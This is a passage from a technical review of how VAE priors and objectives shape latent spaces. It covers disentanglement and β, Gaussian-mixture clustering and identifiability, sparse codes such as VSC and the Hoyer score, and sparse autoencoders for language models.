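| Simon and colleagues, dSprites | Eastwood and Williams | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Simon and colleagues, dSprites | Kim and Mnih | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Simon and colleagues, Shapes3D | Eastwood and Williams | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Simon and colleagues, Shapes3D | Kim and Mnih | 0.84 | 0.71 |

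The diagonal encoder scored higher every time. Rolínek and colleagues' comparison is cleaner than the one that used a flow, because a flow also allows encodings that are not Gaussian. Even with diagonal encoders, the scores on dSprites were far from perfect. The difference was smallest there under the Kim and Mnih metric, at 0.05 with a spread of about 0.10 across ten runs. Mathieu and colleagues used the same dataset and metric, so their experiment may not have been very sensitive to this effect.

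### Perpendicular effects and true factors

Axes with perpendicular effects on the image may not be the axes a person would choose. If an ellipse is tilted at 45 degrees, for example, moving it right and moving it up both change pixels along the same long edges, so the two changes are not perpendicular. Moving it along its length and across its width does produce perpendicular changes, so the restriction favours those directions over horizontal and vertical.

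Whether the favoured axes match the true factors therefore depends on the images, which is why slight alterations to standard datasets made VAEs fail in Zietlow and colleagues' experiments. Kalinin adds that a model can reach a lower loss by encoding an object's class along a dimension already used for continuous variation than by giving the class its own dimension. Such a code can have perpendicular columns everywhere and still mix the two properties.

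Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose making perpendicular effects part of the definition of a factor. They prove that data then determine the factors, up to reordering and separate rescaling, if the factors have independent support, meaning that every combination of their values can occur. The proof also requires that any interaction between factors be visible when one factor changes at a time.

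The condition on combinations is necessary because several coordinate systems can have perpendicular effects. Simon and colleagues use the example of a ball on a rectangular field. One can describe its position by length and width, or by distance and angle from a fixed point, and the coordinates in both pairs have perpendicular effects. The condition selects length and width because every length can occur with every width, whereas the possible distances depend on the angle.

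Their theorem shows that unsupervised learning can recover factors that meet these conditions, even if the factors are correlated. But the properties people care about may not meet the conditions, as the tilted ellipse illustrates.

### Does a larger β strengthen the alignment?

*Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2024) replaces Kumar and Poole's approximation with an exact identity, which averages over all the codes in an encoding and adds a term for the decoder's curvature. A diagonal encoder therefore requires only the average of the combined terms to be diagonal. The columns of the decoder's Jacobian may be far from perpendicular at individual codes, which may explain why VAEs disentangle so inconsistently.

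Allen argues that a larger β helps because it widens the encodings, so the restriction applies over a larger region. In his experiments on dSprites, disentanglement broadly increased with β for encoders with diagonal covariance but showed no clear trend for those with full covariance. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) similarly finds that β affects the lengths of the decoder's columns in the same way as assuming noisier pixels.

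But a larger β can also make the variances more alike. Kumar and Poole's formula gives the penalty for a 45-degree rotation at different values of β, with the decoder from the earlier example held fixed. The β-VAE training objective multiplies the divergence by β.

| β | Best variances before rotation | Divergence after rotation (nats) | Cost in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 and 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
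| 4 | 0.04 and 0.57 | 0.72 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 0.14 and 0.84 | 0.36 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 0.50 and 0.97 | 0.05 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 and 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

The penalty rises at first because β multiplies the divergence, then falls because both variances approach the prior's. In a real model the decoder would also change with β, and dimensions might collapse sooner, so these values only illustrate the two opposing effects.

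Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, found a similar rise and fall in trained networks. They tested eight values of β from 1 to 256 on three datasets, including dSprites, with ten runs each. Two disentanglement scores peaked at intermediate values and fell at high ones. They attribute the fall to a loss of information about the factors, which forces the scores they used toward zero. When they continued training with an extra penalty on reconstruction error, the scores fell less at high β.

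### The paper's two descriptions of β

Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge the diagonal restriction in the body of their paper. After Theorem 2, they cite Rolínek and colleagues and say that β can indirectly influence disentanglement when the encoder is diagonal, because a larger β can reinforce the encoder's existing tendency to reduce dependence between dimensions. So Kumar and Poole are not quite fair to say that Mathieu and colleagues did not consider the restriction's role, though the paper gives it only a short paragraph.

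The paper's conclusion states, less carefully, that for an isotropic Gaussian prior and an encoder with independent noise, "control of overlap is the *only* effect of the β-VAE". Independent noise means a diagonal encoder, so this claim covers the case in which the rotation argument usually fails.

The statement is still defensible in a narrow sense. The Gaussian version of Theorem 1 also holds for diagonal encoders, because rescaling a diagonal covariance keeps it diagonal. After rescaling, β appears only in the reward for noise. But with a diagonal encoder, how much noise a model can tolerate depends on how its axes are oriented. In the earlier example, the determinant of the covariance is 0.0025 before rotation, and the best diagonal fit afterwards has a determinant of 0.00037, so the rotated model gets a smaller reward for noise. Controlling overlap can therefore affect alignment too.

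### The 2D Shapes experiment

Mathieu and colleagues trained β-VAEs on 2D Shapes to test whether a different prior could improve alignment with the true factors. The models had ten code dimensions. The encoder produced 20 numbers per image, enough for a mean and a variance per dimension but no covariances, so its distribution had a diagonal covariance matrix. For each setting, they trained 100 networks and measured alignment with the Kim and Mnih metric.

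Raising β did not improve the score with the isotropic Gaussian prior. Mathieu and colleagues took this as support for Theorem 2, but the theorem does not apply exactly to these encoders, and the result differs from the gains that Higgins and colleagues reported with their own metric. Rolínek and colleagues also found a higher mean score on the same images for a β-VAE than for an ordinary VAE (0.33 compared with 0.21), though scores varied widely between runs.

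Mathieu and colleagues then used Gaussian priors with unequal variances. In one version, they based the prior's standard deviations on the sizes of the dataset's principal components. In another, they started from those values and let training adjust them. At similar reconstruction error, both versions scored higher than the isotropic prior, and the learned version scored highest.

They also tried giving each dimension an independent Student-t prior, with β fixed at 1. Heavier tails improved the score with only a small loss in reconstruction quality. With very heavy tails, the score fell again but stayed above the Gaussian prior's. Mathieu and colleagues suspect that heavy tails may distort the metric. The scores for the two kinds of prior are not directly comparable, because they trained the Gaussian models for 20 passes through the data in batches of 64, and the Student-t models for 40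 passes in batches of 256. This gave the Student-t models half as many updates.

Scores varied greatly between networks with the same settings. Mathieu and colleagues plotted each mean with a band of two standard errors on either side. With 100 networks, the standard deviation of individual scores is five times the band's width on each side. The experiment can therefore detect differences in average scores that are too small to be of much help to someone training a single network.

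Kumar and Poole suggest that rotation invariance may partly explain this variation. Since the encoders were diagonal, other explanations are also plausible. They mention networks that have not reached the best solution, metrics that respond to harmless changes in the code, and the limited size of the dataset.

A Gaussian prior with unequal variances penalizes an ordinary rotation, but this doesn't easily explain the improvement it brings. A model can still divide each dimension by its prior standard deviation, rotate the result and multiply by the standard deviations again, which leaves the prior unchanged. There is no penalty for doing this if the encoder allows any covariance. With a diagonal encoder, the penalty is the same as for an ordinary rotation under the isotropic prior, because rescaling the dimensions turns one model into the other.

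Mathieu and colleagues used the same argument to show that sharpening a Gaussian prior only changes its scale. The Kim and Mnih metric also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so rescaling alone should not affect the score. The unequal prior therefore does not change which codes are optimal. Its advantage probably arises during training, for example because the networks start with some dimensions on a larger scale than others.

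The Student-t result is better evidence that the shape of the prior matters. Rescaling can't turn a Student-t distribution into a Gaussian. A rotation that mixes independent Student-t dimensions makes them dependent, so the rotated codes no longer match the prior. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports a similar benefit from other non-Gaussian priors that divide the latent space into independent groups of dimensions. Combining these priors with existing methods improved the trade-off between disentanglement and reconstruction, and learning the prior's parameters improved it further. However, Kumar and Poole point out that more complicated transformations can still mix the dimensions without changing such a prior.

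## What does clustering require of a latent space?

A latent space is clustered if its codes fall into separate groups with few codes between them. One dimension may separate all the groups, or several may do so jointly, and no dimension has to correspond to a property of the data.

Designers usually describe clusters with a Gaussian mixture prior. With four clusters, it is

p(z) = π₁N(z; μ₁, S₁) + π₂N(z; μ₂, S₂) + π₃N(z; μ₃, S₃) + π₄N(z; μ₄, S₄)

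Each N is a Gaussian with its own mean μ and covariance S, and the weights π add up to 1. To draw a code, the model picks a cluster using the weights as probabilities, then samples from that cluster's Gaussian.

### When do clusters make the dimensions dependent?

Suppose each cluster is equally wide in every direction. The two dimensions of a code are then independent within a cluster. They may still be dependent across the whole mixture, because knowing the value of one can help identify the cluster, and therefore the likely value of the other. The table gives the total correlation for four arrangements of very tight clusters.

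| Cluster centres | Weights | Total correlation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Corners of a square with sides along the axes | Equal | 0 |
| Corners of the same square | 45% for one pair of opposite corners, 5% for the others | 0.37 |
| Corners of the square after a 45-degree turn | Equal | 0.69 |
| Four points along a diagonal line | Equal | 1.39 |

When the clusters at the corners of the upright square have equal weights, knowing that a code is on the left doesn't help predict whether it is at the top or bottom. The unequal weights reproduce the table of cows and camels. After the 45-degree turn, a code in the leftmost cluster must be at middle height, while a horizontally centered code must be at the top or bottom. The turn makes the dimensions dependent but doesn't change the distances between clusters.

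Mathieu and colleagues used the upright square with equal weights in their clustering experiment. The centres are at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and each cluster has a variance of 0.03 in each dimension, or a standard deviation of about 0.17. This prior is exactly the product of two one-dimensional mixtures:

p(z) = [½N(z₁; 0, 0.03) + ½N(z₁; 1, 0.03)] × [½N(z₂; 0, 0.03) + ½N(z₂; 1, 0.03)]

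Its dimensions are therefore independent, so it is compatible with a penalty on total correlation like FactorVAE's. The experiment can test whether a prior produces gaps between groups of codes, which independence alone does not require, but not whether it produces dependence between dimensions, which was a large part of the case for moving beyond disentanglement. To test for dependence, the experiment could have rotated the square so that its sides were not parallel to the axes, or used five equally weighted clusters whose centres did not all lie on a line parallel to one axis.

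### The pinwheel experiment

The data were 400 points in a plane, arranged in four spiral arms like a pinwheel. The codes also had two dimensions, so the model had to rearrange the points but not compress them. Mathieu and colleagues trained the model with their two-weight objective. For the α term, they measured the mismatch with the prior as KL(p(z) ‖ q(z)), which is large when the encodings leave part of the prior uncovered. The dataset was small enough for them to compute the aggregate encoding from all the points at every step, which is impractical for large datasets.

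Raising β made the individual encodings wider, so they overlapped more. When β was too large, the codes lost their meaning and the match to the prior worsened. The match worsened because every point's encoding approaches the same Gaussian at very high β, and a single Gaussian can't have the prior's four separate peaks. The Gaussian with the smallest divergence from this prior covers one cluster and misses the other three, which leaves a divergence of about ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A standard normal prior would avoid this mismatch.

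Raising α always improved the match. It also increased overlap, but only to the point where neighbouring points overlapped noticeably. Even large values did not make the encodings collapse onto one cluster. These results support the claim that the two weights have different effects, at least on a small dataset where the mismatch is easy to estimate.

Mathieu and colleagues presented the results as density plots of the codes. These plots can show four clusters in the right places, but not whether each cluster contains one spiral arm. An encoder that sent half of one arm and half of another to the same corner could produce the same density.

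### How a model assigns a point to a cluster

Other researchers have used mixture priors to sort data into groups without labels. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Deep Embedding*, introduced a model called VaDE that learns the weights, means and variances of the clusters along with the encoder and decoder. To assign an image, VaDE samples a code from its encoding and applies Bayes' rule:

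P(cluster c | z) = π_c N(z; μ_c, S_c) / [π₁N(z; μ₁, S₁) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, S_K)]

The designer chooses the number of clusters, K, in advance. With the square prior from the pinwheel experiment, a code at (0.5, 0) has a 50% probability of belonging to each of the two lower clusters, while a code at (0.4, 0) has a 97% probability of belonging to the left one.

*Deep Unsupervised Clustering with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Dilokthanakul, Mediano and colleagues, 2016) presents a model, the GMVAE, that adds a level above the clusters. The model first draws a continuous variable, which a neural network turns into the means and variances of all the clusters. It then picks a cluster, draws a code from it and decodes the code into an image. Assignment follows the same rule, but the positions of the clusters depend on the upper variable. In a GMVAE trained on MNIST, a collection of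 70,000 images of handwritten digits, changing the cluster changed the digit, while changing the upper variable altered the writing style.

The training objective can work against clustering. One term penalizes cluster assignments that differ from equal probabilities, and the model can avoid this penalty by merging the clusters. This happened when Dilokthanakul and colleagues trained a GMVAE on artificial data made from the arcs of five circles. They prevented it by holding the penalty constant until it exceeded a threshold, which gave the clusters time to separate. The problem did not arise on MNIST. VaDE can also settle into a poor solution early in training, because the reconstruction term is initially too weak to prevent it. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary autoencoder first and fitted a mixture to its codes to get the initial clusters.

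### What does membership tell a reader?

With ten clusters, VaDE's groups agreed with the digit labels for 94.5% of MNIST images, after Jiang and colleagues matched clusters to digits so as to maximise agreement. Fitting a mixture model to the codes of an ordinary VAE after training gave 72.9%. Learning the clusters and codes together therefore helped considerably, although the VaDE figure comes from the run with the best training objective out of ten.

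The GMVAE's accuracy varied more between runs. With ten clusters and one random sample per training estimate, it averaged 78%, and the best run reached 87%. With 30 clusters, the average rose to 93%. These figures are not directly comparable with VaDE's, because Dilokthanakul and colleagues gave each cluster the label of its most confidently assigned test image. Several clusters could share a digit, which makes a high score easier to reach with more clusters.

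In both evaluations, people supplied the labels. If a reader knows only that an image belongs to cluster 7, they can find the other images the model groups with it, but they have to look at some of them to see what they have in common. The groupings also depend on the number of clusters. When Jiang and colleagues allowed only seven, VaDE put 4s with 9s and 3s with 8s. With fourteen, it separated fat 0s from thin 0s and upright 1s from slanted 1s. All of these are reasonable groupings of similar shapes, so finding clusters doesn't establish that they match the categories a person had in mind.

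A high probability of membership can also mislead. Under the square prior, a code at (−3, 0) is more than 17 standard deviations from the nearest centre, yet Bayes' rule assigns it to that cluster with near certainty because the other centres are even farther away. The probability compares clusters with one another and does not measure whether the point resembles any of them. To detect an unusual point, a user would also have to check the density p(z).

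Cluster membership also doesn't describe differences within a cluster. Two images of the digit 2 may differ in slant, thickness and size, and the mixture prior does not require any dimension to correspond to one of these properties. Even perfect clusters therefore explain only part of a code.

### Can a mixture prior determine the latent variables?

Another advantage of a mixture prior is that it can make latent variables identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data determines them up to a simple transformation. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*. Earlier identifiability results for VAEs had required extra information about each data point, such as a class label.

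They assume that codes come from a Gaussian mixture and that a piecewise affine decoder turns them into data, possibly with added noise of a known distribution. An affine function stretches, rotates, shears or shifts its input, and a piecewise affine function applies a different affine function in each region. Neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero, are piecewise affine. The codes can't have more dimensions than the data, but their dimensions need not be independent, and the number of clusters may be unknown.

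What the data determine depends on further conditions:

- **The prior, up to an affine transformation.** The decoder must not fold the latent space too much. Some range of outputs must come from only one code each, and almost no output may come from infinitely many.
- **The decoder as well.** It must be continuous and never give two codes the same output.
- **The individual dimensions, up to reordering, rescaling and shifting.** The dimensions must be independent within each cluster, and there must be two clusters whose variances have a different ratio in every dimension.

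If a decoder folds the latent space, the data may not determine how the clusters are arranged. For example, a decoder that outputs the absolute value of z produces the same data from equal clusters at −2, −1 and 3 as from equal clusters at −2, 1 and 3. Stretching and shifting cannot turn one of these arrangements into the other.

The condition on variances determines the axes. If one cluster has variances of 0.01 and 0.04 and another has 0.01 in both dimensions, the ratios of the first cluster's variances to the second's are 1 and 4. A rotation then introduces a correlation within the first cluster, so only the original axes keep the dimensions independent within every cluster. If the ratios are equal, rescaling can make both clusters circular, and any rotation then keeps the dimensions independent within each cluster.

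The square prior fails this condition because its four clusters have the same variances. But fixing the prior in advance rules out most affine transformations. Only the eight rotations and reflections that map the square onto itself leave the prior unchanged, and these just reorder or flip the dimensions. A standard normal prior, which is a mixture with one component, still allows every rotation.

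This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which covers the square prior because its dimensions are independent. The theorem's alternative codes bend the latent space smoothly, which a piecewise affine decoder can't reproduce exactly. Kivva and colleagues also show that both main assumptions are necessary, because without restrictions on the decoder, or without the mixture, different models can produce the same data.

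### How far does the result apply?

The theorem concerns the exact distribution of the data, but a finite sample may contain little evidence about the difference between two models. A sample contains less evidence about how clusters are arranged when they are better separated. With the square prior, fewer than 1% of codes fall outside blocks that extend 0.49 in both directions around each centre. A piecewise affine decoder could swap two of these blocks and distort only the narrow gaps between them, so in a sample of 400 points only about four would help to distinguish this decoder from the original.

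Kivva and colleagues leave open how many samples are needed. They also point out that their theorem is about maximum likelihood, whereas VAEs maximise a lower bound on the likelihood, and training may not find the best solution in either case. The theorem's assumptions describe how the data arose, not just the network's design, so using a ReLU decoder and a mixture prior does not make them true.

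Their experiments are encouraging but small. In 50 simulated models with two or three clusters, the true parameters always gave the highest likelihood, even in some cases that violated the assumptions. They also trained VaDE five times on a pinwheel with three arms. Two measures of correlation between the codes from different runs averaged 0.87 and 1.0, where 1 is perfect agreement. On MNIST, ten runs of a related model agreed less well, with correlations of about 0.7 on the stricter measure and between 0.91 and 0.94 on the more lenient one. Agreement between runs helps anyone interpreting a code, because an explanation of one run's code may also apply to the next, but it doesn't show that the code has a meaning a person would recognise.

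### Independence between groups of dimensions

Designers can also divide the dimensions themselves into groups, requiring independence between groups but not within them. In an example from *Hierarchical Disentangled Representations*, a handwritten digit's identity should be independent of its style, but stroke width may affect the size of the digit's openings, so there is less reason to make those two independent. *Learning Disentangled Representations via Independent Subspaces* (2019) applies the same idea to faces, giving each part of the face a group of dimensions. Variations within one part may be correlated.

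Esmaeili and colleagues split the total correlation into dependence between groups and dependence within them, and gave each its own weight. On dSprites, with weights of 4 between groups and 3 within them, the model scored 0.78 on the Kim and Mnih metric and 0.74 on Eastwood and Williams' disentanglement score, compared with 0.72 and 0.71 for a β-VAE. This is weak evidence for allowing dependence within groups, since the model still penalized it three times as heavily as an ordinary VAE does. The benchmark's factors are also independent, so allowing dependence had little chance to improve the scores.

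*Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* puts the groups in the prior instead. The density depends on sums of powers of the code's values, with one exponent for combining dimensions within a group and another for combining the groups. The groups are independent of each other, but the dimensions within a group are independent only if the two exponents are equal. For dSprites, the exponents were 2.2 within groups and 2.1 between them. These are nearly equal and close to the Gaussian value of 2, so the prior has very little dependence within groups.

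Disentanglement probably improved mainly because the prior favors certain axes. Exponents above 2 give a flatter distribution than a Gaussian, which fits the square grid of positions in dSprites when the code's axes are horizontal and vertical. Exponents below 2 give a more sharply peaked distribution, which fits the grid better when the axes run along its diagonals. As in the pinwheel experiment, the prior is not the standard one, but the experiment hardly tests the kind of dependence that motivated the change.

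A hierarchy can also connect several data points. *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder* (Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin, 2017) uses data already sorted into groups, such as photographs of the same person. All the photographs in a group share one content code, and each has its own style code. To find the content code, the model multiplies the Gaussian encodings from the individual photographs, which adds up their precisions (the inverses of their variances). The estimate of the content therefore becomes more precise with each photograph. If four photographs each give a variance of 0.2, the combined variance is 0.05.

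A model with a mixture prior infers the groups from the data, but their number has to be set in advance. The multi-level model is trained on data that is already grouped, but it can encode people who were not in that data because it has no fixed list of clusters. Bouchacourt and colleagues tested it on photographs of celebrities, with 48,880 people in the training set and 25,000 others in the test set. Grouping photographs by person takes less work than labelling every factor, because someone has to know which photographs show the same person but not who that person is or how the photographs differ.

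## What does sparsity require of a latent space?

In a sparse representation, each data point uses only a few of the available dimensions, and different data points use different ones. A dimension is off for a data point if its value is at or near zero, and on otherwise. In a representation of clothes, for example, a dimension for sleeve length might be on for shirts and coats but off for trousers.

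A model that switches off the same dimensions for all its data doesn't meet this requirement. If a VAE has 50 dimensions and never uses 40 of them, every image still has a dense ten-dimensional code. In *Variational Sparse Coding*, Tonolini, Jensen and Murray-Smith (2019) discuss earlier VAEs whose priors let the model adjust how many dimensions it uses. They describe those models as selecting a number of dimensions, not as learning sparse codes.

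### The Hoyer score

Mathieu and colleagues measured sparsity with the Hoyer score. For a code y with d dimensions, it is

(√d − ‖y‖₁ / ‖y‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values and ‖y‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squares. With four dimensions, √d is 2 and the denominator is 1, so the score is 2 minus the ratio of the two sums:

| Code | ‖y‖₁ | ‖y‖₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
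| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 3.16 | 0.74 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The score reflects how unevenly a code spreads its values, not just how many are zero. The second and third codes both use two dimensions, but the second scores higher because one of its values is much larger than the other. Dense codes can also score above 0 because some of their values happen to be small. Random codes from a 50-dimensional standard normal distribution, for example, average about 0.23.

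Before calculating the score, Mathieu and colleagues divide each dimension by its standard deviation over the dataset. Suppose the first of four dimensions has a standard deviation of 10 and the others have 1. The code (10, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.72, although every value is one standard deviation from zero. After rescaling, it becomes (1, 1, 1, 1) and scores 0. Without this step, a model could appear sparse just because its dimensions had different scales. The β-VAE encourages such differences by pruning dimensions.

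A high score doesn't show that the dimensions mean anything. If someone sorted images into four groups at random and gave each group its own dimension, every code would score 1.

### Sparse codes for clothes

To encourage sparsity, Mathieu and colleagues gave every dimension the same mixture prior:

p(z) = (1 − γ) N(z; 0, 1) + γ N(z; 0, 0.05)

The broad component represents dimensions that are on, and the narrow one, with a standard deviation of about 0.22, represents those that are off. With γ = 0.8 and 50 dimensions, an average of ten dimensions per code come from the broad component. The components overlap, so a value doesn't always show whether a dimension is on or off. A value of 0.55 is equally likely to come from either component, and 42% of values from the broad one are smaller than that in magnitude. Random codes from this prior have an average Hoyer score of about 0.4.

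They trained the model with their two-weight objective on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. For the α term, which penalizes a mismatch between the aggregate encoding and the prior, they used the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure compares samples from two distributions using a function that scores the similarity of any two samples. They trained eight networks for each setting.

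Replacing a Gaussian prior (γ = 0) with the sparse one (γ = 0.8) made the codes much sparser, generally without worsening reconstruction. The prior had much less effect without the α term. Very large α slightly worsened reconstruction, but raising β worsened it much faster. Sparsity also fell when β was too low or too high, which fits the claim that a structured latent space needs a suitable amount of overlap.

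The α term compared the codes with the prior one dimension at a time, because comparing whole codes made the training signal too noisy. Under this comparison, if a fifth of the images had every dimension on and the rest had every dimension off, each dimension would match its prior perfectly, but no code would be sparse. Mathieu and colleagues argue that the need to reconstruct images should prevent this, since a code with all its values near zero can carry little information through the encoder's noise. They suggest that comparing dimensions separately may still explain a slight drop in sparsity at very large α.

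They then examined a network trained with α = 1,000, β = 1 and γ = 0.8. Trousers, dresses and shirts mostly used different sets of dimensions. Changing one dimension at a time altered the separation between trouser legs, the width of a dress's top or collar, or whether a shirt was loose or fitted. Another dimension changed the sleeves of T-shirts, dresses and coats. These examples are encouraging, but cover only four of the 50 dimensions. Mathieu and colleagues describe this check only for the sparse model, so it doesn't show that the Gaussian model's dimensions were harder to interpret.

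The pattern across classes also conflicts with the prior, which treats the dimensions as independent. Suppose one dimension is on only for trousers and another only for dresses. They are never on together in the data, but the prior draws both from the broad component in 4% of codes. Images generated from those codes could combine features of trousers and dresses. The α term doesn't measure this mismatch because it doesn't depend on relationships between dimensions. A prior that first sampled a type of clothing and then the dimensions to use would fit the pattern better.

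### Variational sparse coding

Variational sparse coding (VSC), a model by Tonolini and colleagues, sets values exactly to zero. For each dimension, its encoder outputs the probability that the dimension is on, and a mean and variance for its value when it is. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab distribution, where the spike is the probability of an exact zero and the slab is the spread of the nonzero values.

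*Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi, 2025) uses a simple form of this prior. If the prior probability that a dimension is on is 1%, an encoder that always turns it on incurs a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, plus the usual penalty on its mean and variance. An encoder that always leaves it off incurs only 0.01 nats. This encourages sparsity because turning on a dimension lowers the total loss only if it improves reconstruction by more than the added penalty.

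Tonolini and colleagues use a more flexible prior. Their model, VSC, learns a set of artificial inputs, and a classifier chooses one for each image. The encoding of that artificial input serves as the image's prior. A separate penalty keeps the activation probabilities close to a level the designer chooses. Mathieu and colleagues point out that VSC places no constraint on the aggregate encoding, but Tonolini and colleagues say their penalty has a similar effect.

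Without precautions, VSC can put most of its information into a few dimensions and leave the others off for almost all images. To prevent this, Tonolini and colleagues begin training with every active value drawn from the same standard normal distribution. At this stage, only the choice of active dimensions can carry information, so the model has to use different combinations for different images. They then gradually let the values depend on the image too.

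They tested VSC on artificial drawings of faces with four optional attributes: a mouth, eyes, a hat and a bow tie. Each attribute appeared in half the drawings and had between three and six continuous properties, for a total of 18. When the models had 18 dimensions, the dimensions of both VSC and a β-VAE correlated clearly with the properties, though VSC separated the properties better. With 60 dimensions, the β-VAE spread the properties over many dimensions, while VSC used only 20 and largely kept the four attributes apart. VSC thus kept the total number of dimensions it used close to the true 18, as well as varying which ones it used from image to image.

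These data suit VSC because many images lack whole groups of properties. On Fashion-MNIST, VSC used similar dimensions for T-shirts and shirts but different ones for T-shirts and trousers. Turning on individual dimensions in the code for a T-shirt added long sleeves, or buttons and a collar.

However, VSC does not require images of the same class to use the same dimensions. Sangari Abiz and colleagues add a penalty on differences between the activation probabilities of images in a class. This makes a class easier to describe as a whole, but requires class labels. It may also make the model less likely to represent features that only some members of a class have, such as a hood on a coat.

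### Can sparsity determine the factors?

Sparse codes can mix the true factors. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues applies to the sparse prior used by Mathieu and colleagues, because the prior's dimensions are continuous and independent. But sparsity elsewhere in a model can help determine the factors.

*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) assumes that each observed feature depends on only a few factors. In film ratings, for example, a film may belong to only a few genres. The paper's sparse VAE learns which factors affect each feature, using a prior that pushes most of these connections towards zero. The codes can still be dense, since a viewer may have some interest in every genre. The sparsity is in the decoder, so a prior on the codes cannot express it.

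Moran and colleagues prove that the data determine the factors, up to reordering and separate transformations of each one, if every factor has at least two anchor features, which depend on that factor alone and in the same way. The anchors don't have to be known in advance. Suppose two factors each have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. Two features that equal the first factor plus independent noise have a covariance of 1 with each other, but only 0.6 with a feature that equals the second factor plus independent noise. The larger covariance shows which anchors belong to the same factor. Mixing the factors is ruled out because an anchor would then depend on both.

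The factors may be correlated, but each factor's variance must exceed its covariance with any other. If every news article about sport also covered politics and vice versa, a model could not separate the two topics. The proof also requires anchors to vary together more strongly than they vary with other features. Each feature must mean the same thing in every example, as a gene or film does. Images don't meet this condition, because the same pixel can show a face in one photograph and sky in another.

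In simulations with two correlated factors, the sparse VAE recovered them better than an ordinary VAE at every level of correlation, though its performance declined once the correlation exceeded 0.4. VSC recovered the factors worse than the ordinary VAE, probably because the simulated data had sparse connections from factors to features but not sparse factors. VSC also did worse on real film ratings. Its average negative log-likelihood on held-out data, where lower is better, was 192.2, compared with 175.9 for the ordinary VAE and 170.9 for the sparse VAE. Putting sparsity in the wrong place can therefore make a model worse.

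A sparse decoder also doesn't guarantee a sparse encoder, as Chang, Han and colleagues (2020) explain in *Sparse Encoding for More-Interpretable Feature-Selecting Representations in Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*. Suppose three features are x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₁ + z₂ and x₃ = z₂ + z₃. Each feature depends on at most two factors, but recovering z₃ requires all three features, since z₃ = x₃ − x₂ + x₁. Someone who looked only at the decoder might wrongly conclude that z₃ comes from x₃ alone. Chang and colleagues' method makes the encoder sparse instead, so users can see which medical records determine each number in a patient's code.

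Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, look for sparsity in how factors change. Their data are sequences of observations, sometimes with a record of the actions taken. They assume each factor depends on only a few earlier factors or actions, and learn a graph of these connections along with the code. If the learned model fits the data perfectly and its graph has no more connections than the true one, the true graph determines which factors may remain mixed. This theorem also assumes a smooth, invertible decoder, factors that are independent given the past, and effects that are sufficiently strong and varied.

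When actions are the only influence, a true factor doesn't depend on the learned version of another factor if some action affects the first but not the second. Suppose one action moves a cup both horizontally and vertically, and another moves a ball in both directions. The model can separate the cup from the ball, but not the cup's horizontal position from its vertical position. Separating the two positions completely requires one action that changes only the horizontal position and another that changes only the vertical position. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien illustrate the theory in simulations, where they know the true graph.

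### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Sparse autoencoders apply the same criterion to already trained models. As a language model processes text, each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder converts these into a longer code, and researchers hope that each dimension of the code, or feature, corresponds to a concept. They have found features that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge or to Hebrew text.

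A longer code is needed because of superposition, where a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by adding their directions together. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that sparse codes can separate these concepts. Under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify data represents the underlying factors through a linear transformation. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, then give conditions under which the factors can be recovered. The paper also cites a study in which sparse codes for words raised people's accuracy at spotting an unrelated word from 57% to 71%.

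Using a sparsity penalty to identify the concepts in an activation depends on few concepts being active at once. Suppose a network with two dimensions represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (1, 0) could mean that the first concept is on with strength 1, or that the three have strengths of 2, 1 and 1. A penalty on total strength favors the first explanation, which has a total of 1 instead of 4. But if all three concepts have strength 1, they cancel out, and the explanation with the lowest total is that none of them is on.

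For an activation x, a sparse autoencoder calculates a code z and tries to minimise

‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. Each column of D is the direction for one feature, and b is a constant offset. R(z), for example the sum of a code's values, penalizes codes that use too much of the dictionary, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Unlike a VAE, the standard design adds no noise to its codes and has no term that matches their aggregate distribution to a prior.

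### Assumptions about the shape of concepts

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that the design of a sparse autoencoder determines which concepts it can find. They compare three common designs with their own, called SpaDE:

| Design | How it chooses active features | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative values to zero | A flat boundary can separate each concept from the others |
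| JumpReLU | Sets values below a learned threshold to zero | The same |
| TopK | Keeps a fixed number, k, of the largest values | Concepts differ in direction and need equal numbers of features |
| SpaDE | Favours features whose stored reference points are close to the activation | Distance separates the concepts |

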